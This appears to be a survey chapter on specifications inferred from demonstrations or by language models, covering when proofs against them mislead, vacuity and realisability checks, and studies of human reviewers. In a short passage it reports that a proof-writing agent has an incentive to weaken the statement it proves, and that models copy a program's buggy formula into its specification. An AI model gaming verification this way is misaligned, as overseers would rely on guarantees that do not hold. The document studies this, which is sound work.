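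One study used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, received each program with its requirement and wrote a specification, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification. If the program was faulty, a specification faithful to the requirement should have made the proof fail.

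One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a ring at each step. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond ring by ring, as the problem does, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Copying the formula therefore makes a proof easier to get, but it also allows an incorrect program to pass. If the program had returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, the proof would still have succeeded against a specification with the same wrong formula.

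Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications for faulty programs into five categories:

| Category | Proof | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | fails | The specification states the requirement, which the program violates |
| Wrong | fails | The specification doesn't match the requirement |
| Misled | passes | The specification describes what the faulty program does |
| Weak | passes | The specification is too loose to exclude the fault |
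| Other | either | The researchers' checks were inconclusive |

Weak specifications are too permissive. Misled specifications are usually too restrictive as well, because requiring a wrong answer rules out the correct one.

For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a correct specification. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors or failed for the wrong reason. A smaller number passed:

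| Model | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Misled | Weak | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Faulty share of all that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 | 73 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 126 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 | 78 | 47% |

Between 4% and 9% of the faulty programs passed, but few correct programs passed either. With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the programs that passed were faulty. That share would be lower in a collection with fewer faulty programs. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, and models that reason at length may do better.

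The low pass rate for faulty programs is partly due to the verifier's limits. Among faulty programs with no branches or loops, where proofs are easiest, 40% passed with GPT-5.4-mini, 31% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 13% with GPT-5.5. Almost no programs with nested loops passed, whether faulty or correct. A better verifier could therefore pass more faulty programs unless the specifications also improve.

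The split between misled and weak is less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues made it automatically by running each faulty program on up to 40 test inputs and checking the specification during each run. They called a passing specification weak if at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers satisfied it and at most 10% of the runs with right answers violated it. Otherwise they called it misled. But every run of a faulty program satisfies a specification that exactly copies the program's formula, so these criteria would label such a copy weak. Better evidence comes from the 150 specifications the researchers read themselves. They found 48 misled and 27 weak, so copying the fault does seem to be the more common problem.

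Wang and colleagues also tried having the model work out the requirement before it saw the code, and then revise its specification after each proof attempt. Across the three models, this raised the share of correct programs that passed from 18% to 24%, and the share of faulty programs with a correct specification from 25% to 29%. But revision didn't help GPT-5.5 with faulty programs. Its share of correct specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. A failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is at fault, so a model that keeps revising the specification until the proof succeeds may end up specifying the buggy behavior.

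## What a proof against an inferred specification establishes

When a verifier reports success, it has proved that B ⊆ L, where B is the set of the system model's behaviours and L is the set of traces the inferred specification accepts. The people who wanted the proof care about whether B ⊆ T, where T is the set of traces the intended specification accepts. Whether that also holds depends on how L and T overlap, which the verifier can't determine.

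### Three ways the sets can overlap

A proof that a system meets an inferred specification shows that B ⊆ L, where B is the set of traces the system can produce and L is the set the specification allows. If L is a subset of T, the set of traces people accept, then B is also a subset of T. An inferred specification can therefore wrongly exclude acceptable traces and still support a valid conclusion about what people want. If L includes traces outside T, B can include traces that people would reject.

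| Relation | Example on the coloured grid | What a successful proof shows | What a counterexample shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L inside T | Never touch lava or water, and reach a charger | Every modelled behaviour is acceptable | Possibly nothing, since a robot that gets wet and dries off is acceptable |
| L contains T | Never touch lava, and reach a charger | The robot avoids lava and recharges, perhaps while wet | A real fault |
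| Partial overlap | Never touch lava, reach a charger, and visit a drying tile before the first recharge | The robot avoids lava and recharges, perhaps after getting wet again | Possibly nothing, since a dry robot may go straight to the charger |

In the first row, the proof does not reveal wasted effort. A controller that walks forty tiles around a shallow puddle passes, and the proof does not show that a shorter route was fine. In the second row, the proof does not reveal the wet recharge. In the third row, it can miss both faults, and neither a pass nor a failure is reliable evidence about the intended rule.

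Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, measured how often an inexact formula is merely too strict, which is harmless. Their formulas come from English sentences, not demonstrations, but the set argument is the same. They had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro translate requirements for a simulated vehicle into LTL, then synthesised a controller from each formula. They knew the intended formula in every case. With one query per requirement, they obtained a controller 88.54% of the time. In 34.52% of all cases, they obtained a controller but its formula wasn't equivalent to the intended one. In 22.68% of all cases, the controller's formula also failed to imply the intended one. So about a third of these inexact formulas were merely too strict, and their controllers were safe to use. The 22.68% is an upper limit on bad controllers, since a controller can behave acceptably even when its formula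 allows unacceptable behaviour.

One remedy is to query the model ten times, group equivalent answers, and join the most common groups with "and". The joined formula is at least as strict as each part, so it implies the intended formula whenever any part does. A calibration set of 300 specifications with known answers determines how many groups to join. For a target risk of 15%, the method joined three groups, which cut the risk from 22.68% to 13.49% and still produced a controller 84.55% of the time. For a target of 10%, the only setting that qualified never issued a controller.

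The same method would work on formulas learned from demonstrations, since a conjunction of formulas that fit every recording also fits every recording. But the conjunction supplies a missing rule only if at least one candidate formula contains it, and it also includes the candidates' accidental rules.

B is also a set of *modelled* behaviours, and the model can be wrong even when the specification isn't. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook model from the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's implementation. Such models, when written by leading language models, scored close to 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the code.

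### A correct proof and a robot in lava

Suppose the demonstrations come from a map with water, drying tiles and chargers but no lava. The learner returns "eventually recharge" together with the drying rule. It has no lava rule, because nobody had any lava to avoid. Someone then uses the formula on this map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
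| Upper row | plain | plain | plain | plain | plain |
| Lower row | start | plain | lava | plain | recharge |

A shortest-path controller takes the lower row, which needs four moves, instead of the safe route through the upper row, which needs six. Its only behaviour is the trace *plain, plain, lava, plain, recharge*. The verifier checks that the robot recharges at some step and that it never recharges wet. Both properties hold, the second because the trace contains no water. The proof therefore succeeds and is correct, even though the robot crosses lava.

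The labelling function worked too. The trace contains "lava" in plain sight, and the formula simply doesn't mention it.

Let M be the set of traces that a map makes possible. A proof against L establishes acceptable behaviour on that map as long as every trace in both L and M is also in T. The omission was harmless on the original map because no route could touch lava, so this condition held, but it fails on the second map.

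### Why synthesis widens the gap

An engineer who writes a controller by hand usually knows to avoid lava, even if the formula doesn't require it. B then stays inside T for reasons unrelated to L. A synthesis procedure has only the formula, the map and a cost function to minimise. Safety rules mostly forbid things that would otherwise be convenient, so omitting one tends to allow a route with a lower value of that function, which the procedure then selects.

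This is why a good accuracy figure for an inferred rule can be misleading. Suppose the rule misjudges 1% of traces drawn the way the demonstrations were drawn, and on a new map it accepts 10,000 routes to the charger, 100 of which cross lava. A robot that picked among the 10,000 at random would cross lava on one trip in a hundred, but a robot that always takes the shortest route would cross it on every trip if that route is one of the 100. The shortest route is more likely to cross lava than a route picked at random, because going straight through a lava field is shorter than going around it.

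In general, the controller's share of misjudged traces is at most r × ε, where ε is the share of demonstration-like traces that the rule misjudges and r is the largest factor by which the controller produces any trace more often than the demonstrators did. With ε = 0.01, if the controller always takes one route that the demonstrators took once in 10,000 trips, r is 10,000 and the bound is 100, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. For the same ε, guaranteeing a share of at most 5% requires that the controller produce no trace more than five times as often as the demonstrators did. A controller that imitates people might meet this condition, but an optimiser generally won't, and if it finds a route that no demonstrator would ever take, r is infinite.

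So the proof shows that the controller agrees with the rule in every case. The rule still agrees with the people only on average, and a proof cannot turn that average into agreement in every case.

Bayat and Jungers also give an average guarantee, but they average over tasks instead of traces. They count the formula for a task as wrong if it accepts even one unacceptable trace, so the bound still holds when an optimiser searches for bad traces within a task. The bound can fail if someone chooses unusual tasks, because the guarantee assumes that future requirements resemble those in the calibration set. It also requires a few hundred tasks for which somebody already has the right formula, and these are hard to get where people turned to inference because they couldn't write formulas.

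### Checking a system against its own behaviour

Checking is circular when someone infers a specification from recordings of a system and then verifies the same system against it. In the extreme case, the specification allows exactly what the system does, so the proof is a tautology.

More data can make this worse. Suppose a delivery robot has a bug that makes it recharge while wet on one trip in 500. With 100 recorded trips, there is an 82% chance that none shows the bug. The learner may then infer the rule that the robot must dry off before recharging, and the verifier, which examines all possible trips, finds the bug. With 5,000 recorded trips, the bug is almost certain to appear. A learner that must fit every recording then has to infer a specification that allows recharging while wet, so the proof succeeds despite the bug. A learner that tolerates some noise might still discard the bad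 trips.

A circular check is still useful. When the proof fails, some unrecorded execution breaks a pattern that all the recorded ones followed, and that execution is worth examining. Verifying a new version of a program against a rule inferred from the old version will show where the behaviour changed. But the check can't detect a fault that the recordings already contain. Detecting one requires a specification from a source other than the system, such as human demonstrations, a written requirement, or the behaviour of other programs that use the same interface. Ammons and colleagues used the last of these, checking programs against a rule mined from other programs.

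A single language model can now write the system model, the specification and the proof, which can make verification more circular. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug.

### Tests that help, and their blind spots

A proof can succeed vacuously, meaning that part of the formula had no effect on the result. *LASA* (2025), on checking chip designs, gives the standard example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system that never sends a request. A vacuity checker replaces part of the formula with something stricter. If the proof still succeeds, that part made no difference. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to formulas with time bounds, such as "within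 10 seconds, either the speed exceeds 100, or it exceeds 80 within a further 10 seconds". The first condition is redundant because any car above 100 is already above 80.

Engineers quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) say that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now include a vacuity test as a standard step.

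A related failure comes from assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus repeat an example in which a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number without flagging the assumption. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formalised claim became provable.

On the lava map, a vacuity checker would flag the drying rule, because the map has no water. It wouldn't flag the missing lava rule, because it only tests whether each part of the formula matters.

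A specification is **realisable** if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Checking this catches contradictions and impossible demands, such as an inferred rule that every robot must visit a drying tile on a map that has none. A specification that fails the check is not always wrong, because a correct one can also be impossible to satisfy in a particular place. In the benchmark of Bayat and Jungers, 3.37% of the *intended* specifications were unrealisable for their vehicle.

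The realisability test can't detect a rule that is too permissive, because loosening a rule never makes it harder to satisfy. For example, the formula "true" is always realisable. Worse, a team that keeps adjusting a specification until it becomes realisable is likely to loosen it.

The adjustment is often an assumption about the environment. Specifications for reactive synthesis, which builds controllers that respond to an environment as it acts, typically have the form "if these assumptions hold, then the system guarantees the following". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a communication bus between two devices. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. A bus that stayed locked forever would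 make this impossible, so the designer makes the specification realisable by assuming that nobody ever locks the bus. If someone does lock it, the controller can do anything and still satisfy the specification.

A learner could easily infer that assumption from recordings in which nobody locked the bus. Georgescu and colleagues warn that people, too, may choose an assumption because it makes synthesis succeed, whether or not it describes the real environment. Repairs can also drop guarantees unnecessarily. One earlier method repaired the arbiter by deleting both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Assuming only that the bus always becomes available again would have kept every guarantee.

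In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024), the robot checks for broken assumptions during a task, such as when an obstacle the user described as fixed starts to move. It then relaxes the assumption and searches for a new way to finish the task. The method helps only with assumptions that somebody wrote down.

A team can check the inferred rule against labelled traces that were held out from inference. If the rule classifies all 300 held-out traces correctly, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, since a rule with a 1% error rate would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, just under 5%. This is again an average-case figure, with the same limits. If the held-out traces are more demonstrations from the lava-free map, the rule that omits lava classifies them all correctly. Unacceptable traces, or traces from other maps, are far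 more informative.

**Mutation of the system.** The last test breaks the system on purpose and checks whether the proof fails. rtlprecheck (2026), an anonymous demonstration, applies this test to BOOM, an open-source processor. The testers changed three lines so that the processor would hang if two rare events coincided. The solver had proved an automatically generated property for the original design, and it found a counterexample to that property in the altered design in 17 seconds. This is one hand-picked bug, so it illustrates the technique but gives little evidence of how often such properties catch faults.

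Gabel and Su also broke programs, but they used ordinary tests to judge a mined rule. Here a verifier checks the broken program against the specification, which may be too weak to rule out the fault.

On the grid, the test would have revealed the missing lava rule before anyone moved the robot. The tester would keep the controller fixed and recolour one tile at a time on a straight route of three plain tiles between the start and the charger.

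| New colour of one tile on the route | Inferred rule | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drying | accepts | accept |
| Recharge | accepts | accept |
| Water | rejects | reject |
| Lava | accepts | reject |

A program can generate all twelve variants without information about which colours are dangerous, but a person has to check the nine that pass and notice that three of them send a robot through lava. The variants can't include hazards that have no proposition of their own, such as wet paint.

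### Combining a learned task with a hand-written safety rule

People who can't write down a whole task can often write down the one or two things that must never happen. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) use such constraints to make part of the inferred specification trustworthy.

The learner builds a prefix tree of the demonstrations and, like the early specification miners, merges similar states to form a probabilistic automaton. Merging lets the learner generalise but also causes its errors. For example, if it merges the states "wet" and "dry", the automaton lets a wet robot recharge.

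To prevent this, the user supplies a safety rule, which the method translates into a second automaton. The method then pairs every state in the tree with the state that the safety automaton would be in at that point. Two states can merge only if their safety states are the same, so "wet" and "dry" stay apart. Every path through the original tree is a demonstration, so if no demonstration breaks the rule, every path obeys it. Each merge preserves the pairing, so every path through the finished automaton is also a path through the safety automaton, and the learned specification accepts no trace that breaks the rule.

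Watanabe and colleagues tried this on the coloured grid with the same five demonstrations as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. A parameter α controls how readily the learner merges states.

- With α = 0.4 and no safety rule, it learned to recharge and to dry off first when wet. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that visited the drying tile happened to do so.
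- With α = 4 and no safety rule, the automaton required nothing except reaching a charger.
- With α = 4 and the safety rule, the automaton was small and contained both the task and the rule.

How to choose α in advance is an open problem, according to Watanabe and colleagues. The safety rule makes a bad choice much less dangerous.

A simpler approach is to learn the automaton and then delete the unsafe transitions. This gives the same guarantee but requires rescaling the remaining probabilities. On the five demonstrations, it produced a 13-state automaton whose probabilities were on average about 22 times further from the true ones.

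For synthesis, Watanabe and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent and look for a strategy that completes the task whatever the opponent does. In one test, an underwater vehicle had to find a shipwreck and catch a moving school of fish. It completed the learned task in all 1,000 simulated runs. In another, a robot arm used a task learned from three demonstrations to pour drinks beside a person who could borrow the bottles. The method also produced correct plans on grids with a different layout from the recorded one, including a grid where lava forced the robot to a distant charger. For those plans, however, the researchers picked an automaton that was close to the true one, and a user who didn't know the true one couldn't make that choice.

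The method guarantees that L lies inside the hand-written safe set. In the lava example, adding "never touch lava" by hand would force the controller to take the six-move route. The rest of L can still be wrong in either direction, as the one-step rule about the charger shows.

The hand-written part can be wrong too. The safety rule for the grid lets a wet robot recharge without visiting a drying tile if it waits about ten steps, on the assumption that it dries by itself, but the task as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first defined it doesn't allow that. For the drinks, the rule in English was that the third bottle must never come before the other two, but the printed formula constrains only the step immediately after the third bottle. If a trace can contain a step at which nothing is poured, the formula accepts the third bottle, a pause, and then the first. Specialists wrote that formula,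 and their mistake is the same kind that *Little Tricky Logic* found people making.

### Documented failures

There seems to be no published account of a deployed controller that failed because someone had verified or synthesised it against a wrong inferred specification. This is only mildly reassuring, because most controllers built from inferred specifications have run on grids, in simulators or on laboratory robot arms. An accident investigator would also have to trace the fault past the controller and the proof to the specification to identify such a case.

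The closest incident involves software whose specification was not inferred from behaviour. Ten AI agents built a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct, according to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*. Later testing ran the program 105 million times. The result, quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), was no memory errors in the verified application code and two bugs outside what the proofs covered. The bugs were in the part that nobody had specified, so they did not contradict the proofs.

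### When proofs become cheap

For most of the field's history, proofs took so much work that few people had to worry about proving the wrong thing at scale. Tolmach and Klaus recall that experts spent years on the specification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, before any proof mattered. That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the amount of proof code at a billion lines and observes that people now ask what there is to prove rather than how to prove it.

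In the Anthropic project, the properties came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points don't crash under stated conditions, and Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its own proof. "Doesn't crash" is a sensible specification because almost nobody wants a library to crash. Nearly all behavior people would accept satisfies it, so a counterexample is almost always a real bug. But a library that always returns the wrong answer without crashing also satisfies it.

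Proving more than the absence of crashes requires someone to state what the right answer is, and that hasn't become easier as quickly as proving has. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that the main human bottleneck was writing and auditing the definitions and theorem statements. Machine help is less reliable with statements than with proofs. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

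Inference from demonstrations is an obvious way to fill the gap, but it carries an added risk when proofs are easy to produce. A team can now have a learner propose fifty formulas and keep those that the team's controller provably satisfies. Any controller that satisfies a strict formula also satisfies every looser version of it, so this procedure favours permissive formulas and would never reject one because of the missing lava rule.

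## Can people recognise a wrong specification?

A verifier can't detect that a lava rule is missing, so a person has to. Researchers who infer formulas often suggest that people can do this because formulas are readable. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* makes the claim of readability in its title, and Roy, Pote and colleagues limited the nesting of operators to keep formulas readable.

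The claim is plausible for short formulas. Someone who has learned a few symbols can read G ¬lava ∧ F recharge, whereas nobody can read a task off the weights of a neural network. But to see that this formula is wrong, a reviewer has to think of a trace that it wrongly accepts, such as *water, recharge*, and the formula doesn't mention water.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. Three of these cited social-science research in support. None had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret a specification.

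### Misreadings that hide errors

The participants in *Little Tricky Logic* were better at reading formulas than at writing them. Researchers who had used LTL got 15% of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. When translating from English into formulas, the researchers got 28% wrong and each group of students got 47% wrong.

Two of the common misreadings happen to hide errors that learners make. Half of one group of students, and nine of the 11 in another, read "x until y" as if y might never happen. Suppose a learner returns G(water → (¬recharge U drying)), which is too restrictive because it rejects a robot that gets wet and never recharges again. A reviewer who misreads "until" in this way will think the formula means exactly the same as the intended drying rule, and so approve it.

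The other misreading is to add an "always" that the formula doesn't contain. A reader may take ¬lava to mean "never on lava", although it constrains only the first step. The robust learner of Fahim and colleagues omitted the "always" when it returned ¬x₀ for a rule that was meant to hold at every step. A reviewer who mentally supplies the operator won't notice that it is missing.

### Rules for a grid game

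Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could catch errors. Each participant saw 30 pairs, each with a game map and an STL specification. In the game, a blue agent had to avoid motionless red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. For each pair, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan satisfies it.

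Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants were right about valid specifications significantly more often than wrong, but they were wrong significantly more often than right about specifications that were too permissive, meaning that they allowed a losing plan. Such errors are dangerous because they can lead a reviewer to approve a faulty specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. On the lava map, a reviewer who did this would find the safe route through the upper row and approve a formula that also allows the route through lava.

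The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, expecting the format to matter. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the specification and the depth of its nesting made no significant difference either, although the specifications were all fairly small, with 17 to 49 symbols.

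Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident in their answers, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too little to help anyone relying on their verdicts.

Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Vinter on the specification language Z, which found that years of experience best predicted accurate interpretation. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Experts in formal methods may also have little practice at auditing specifications, since they usually build them instead.

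### Drawing routes before answering

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 participants and a similar game. The blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red one. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

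The researchers compared three conditions. In two of them, participants had to draw routes that satisfied the specification before they could answer. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". In one of these two conditions, software also checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
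| --- | --- | --- |
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, though the extra work about doubled the time. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. The overall average of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% in the first study, because with two possible answers a random guess is right half the time.

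The routes participants drew partly explain the failure. Without checking, 34% of the routes didn't satisfy the specification. But when a specification was invalid, the participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to draw winning routes, but those routes didn't reveal the losing ones that the specification also allowed. Three winning routes can't prove a specification valid, because a single losing route that satisfies it makes it invalid.

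If the software also confirmed that the route lost, participants in the checking condition could hardly have rejected a valid specification. Most of their errors should therefore have been approvals of invalid specifications, so it is odd that the analysis of all three conditions together found no significant effect of validity.

One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. A reviewer of the recharging formula could likewise ask how a robot trying to touch lava could do so without breaking any rule.

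These specifications were harder to read than most of the formulas in the earlier examples. Hurley and colleagues wrote "always" and "eventually" as words, but they gave every location as coordinates because a rule about distance from a hostile agent would have made the task too easy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about formulas that use names like "lava", since a reviewer can at least see which hazards appear in the formula.

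### Assertions about programs

Programmers face a similar task when a language model writes an assertion, a condition that a program's result must satisfy. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten functions each. Each function came with a description of what it should do and one assertion about its output. The programmers judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

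Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not their judgement was right. Experience with programming, Python or assertions didn't predict accuracy.

An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected some correct output, so all the incorrect ones were too restrictive. Participants did worst on an assertion about a function that returns the sorted elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The assertion compared the result with a list that kept the duplicates from the first input, here [1, 1], and so rejected the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

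The participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour, which is relevant to permissive errors. For correct assertions, the ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could detect, and Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively. But the correlation was only 0.18, too weak for anyone to rely on the ratings to find a missing rule.

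Explanations in English didn't improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Participants who saw explanations that left out part of the assertion were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no explanation. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between partial and exact explanations was. Participants who saw partial explanations were also more confident than those who saw none (4.25 against 3.99).

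People may approve incorrect assertions partly because they judge them too quickly. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they approved. When ten more programmers thought aloud while making 50 judgements, they often worked out a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion that an assertion was wrong. They seldom examined assertions that looked right as closely. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong.

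The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, but this may not make the reviewer's job easier, because the mistakes that remain may be the subtle ones.

### Why an earlier study found the task easy

Two older experiments with Daikon, a tool that infers conditions from a program's test runs, seem to contradict each other. In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) had 33 experienced programmers annotate small Java programs so that the ESC/Java checker could prove they had no run-time errors. Some participants started with Daikon's suggestions. The researchers had deliberately run Daikon on poor tests, so between 17% and 63% of the suggestions were wrong, depending on the program and the tests.

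Most participants who received the suggestions said that removing the wrong ones was easy. On two of the three programs, 98% of participants' final annotations were correct, and on the third 87% were. The suggestions did not measurably reduce accuracy. On the two easier programs, 69% of participants with help from Daikon or another tool finished the task, compared with 33% of those without.

In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) gave 30 students printouts of Java classes with 84 to 127 inferred conditions each and asked which conditions were correct. Depending on the class and the group of students, participants misclassified an average of 9% to 32% of the correct conditions and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. Neither grades nor professional experience predicted who would do well.

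The checker probably accounts for most of the difference. ESC/Java flagged the annotations it couldn't verify, so the programmers in the earlier study rarely had to recognise an error unaided. The students had no such tool. In the earlier study, an annotation was wrong if it was not true of the program, which a machine can check, but no tool can check a formula against an intention that exists only in someone's head.

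### What an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is useful only if correct specifications get it more often than incorrect ones. The approval rate for correct specifications divided by the rate for incorrect ones is the factor by which an approval should raise the odds that a specification is correct.

| Reviewers and material | Correct ones approved | Incorrect ones approved | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
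| Programmers, Python assertions | 73.9% | 51.0% | 1.4 |
| Graduate students, stack class | 90.9% | 44.5% | 2.0 |
| Graduate students, matrix class | 75.9% | 26.1% | 2.9 |
| Graduate students, polynomial class | 71.4% | 53.9% | 1.3 |
| Undergraduates, stack class | 74.5% | 58.6% | 1.3 |
| Undergraduates, matrix class | 69.0% | 39.9% | 1.7 |
| Undergraduates, polynomial class | 68.3% | 45.3% | 1.5 |

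The first row uses results from Kaufman and colleagues, and the other rows use results from Staats and colleagues. The students could leave conditions unanswered, and the table counts unanswered incorrect conditions as approved, so the students' factors may be slightly too low.

The stack class had 55 correct conditions and 30 incorrect ones. An average undergraduate reviewing them would keep about 41 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones. This would reduce the share of incorrect conditions from 35% to 30%.

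More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. If each approval multiplies the odds that a specification is correct by 1.4, three independent approvals multiply them by about 3. Encouragingly, few conditions fooled everybody in the experiment of Staats and colleagues. But for the function that finds common elements, 92% of programmers approved the correct assertion and 90% approved the incorrect one, so even unanimous approval would be almost no evidence that an assertion was correct.

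### Reviewing one's own requirement

The researchers set the requirements in all these experiments because they couldn't have marked the answers otherwise. Someone who taught a robot to recharge knows more about what they want than a volunteer knows about a grid game, and might notice at once that the formula doesn't mention lava. But if they had never thought about lava, the formula would look complete to them. The experiments don't show which is more common.

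The box-packing study of Cuellar and colleagues suggests that people can know a requirement and still fail to express it. Participants saw arrangements that followed 12 rules, and then wrote specifications. Between 80% and 86% of them included each of the first three rules, but no more than 9% included any of the last six. Inference from their demonstrations was more reliable. A reviewer therefore can't count on writing a correct specification to compare with the learner's, but might still recognise a correct rule when shown one. The comparison didn't test this.

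The incentives were also artificial. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer, and an engineer who could be blamed for an accident would presumably take more care. But participants approved too many specifications even though half were invalid. In a real project, where most specifications might be valid, reviewers would have more reason to expect the next one to be valid.

### Aids for reviewers

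*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) provides the best evidence that an interface can help. In its system, ASQ-IT, people ask about an agent's behaviour by specifying a start state, an end state and constraints, which together form an LTLf query. Participants with no training in logic understood the queries and their results, and found the system easier with practice. However, some had difficulty with the constraints, which people would need to express a rule like "never touch lava". Matching queries to behaviour, as participants did, is also easier than looking for behaviour that a specification should have excluded.

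*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain each part of a formula they generate, and suggests drawing formulas as timelines so that non-experts can check them. A timeline might prevent the misreading of "until". Kaufman and colleagues' results are a reason to test the written explanations before relying on them, especially when a model might leave something out.

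A model that has seen the requirement may describe what the formula was supposed to mean rather than what it actually means. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) avoids this by having one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the requirement. A second model then judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. A person no longer has to make the comparison, but the method needs a written requirement, and people often turn to demonstrations because they don't have one.

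Careful expert review does find errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author compared 300 formal problem statements with their descriptions, using a set question for each part. The review found 21 of the 22 problems with confirmed errors, but this doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. In a comparison covering 14 problems with specification errors, both the review and attempts to prove things about the statements caught the error in only three. With so little overlap, some errors may well have escaped both methods.

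Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases, such as trajectories that only just satisfy an STL formula. If a rule requires a robot to stay at least 1 unit from an obstacle, a route that passes at exactly 1 unit would show the reviewer how close the robot may come. This should help reviewers notice a badly chosen threshold. It would help them less in noticing a missing rule, because robustness measures only the margins of rules in the formula.

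Reviewers could also judge examples instead of reading the formula. All 27 participants in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) taught a robot to set a table. Roy and Huang propose that people label traces chosen to tell candidate formulas apart, but they have not yet tested this with human users.

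## Asking questions that separate candidate specifications

Someone who doesn't notice that a formula lacks the rule about drying off before recharging may still object at once to a robot that recharges while wet. A learning algorithm can therefore present traces for people to accept or reject. If the traces are well chosen, a few of these judgments can resolve ambiguities that many similar demonstrations would leave.

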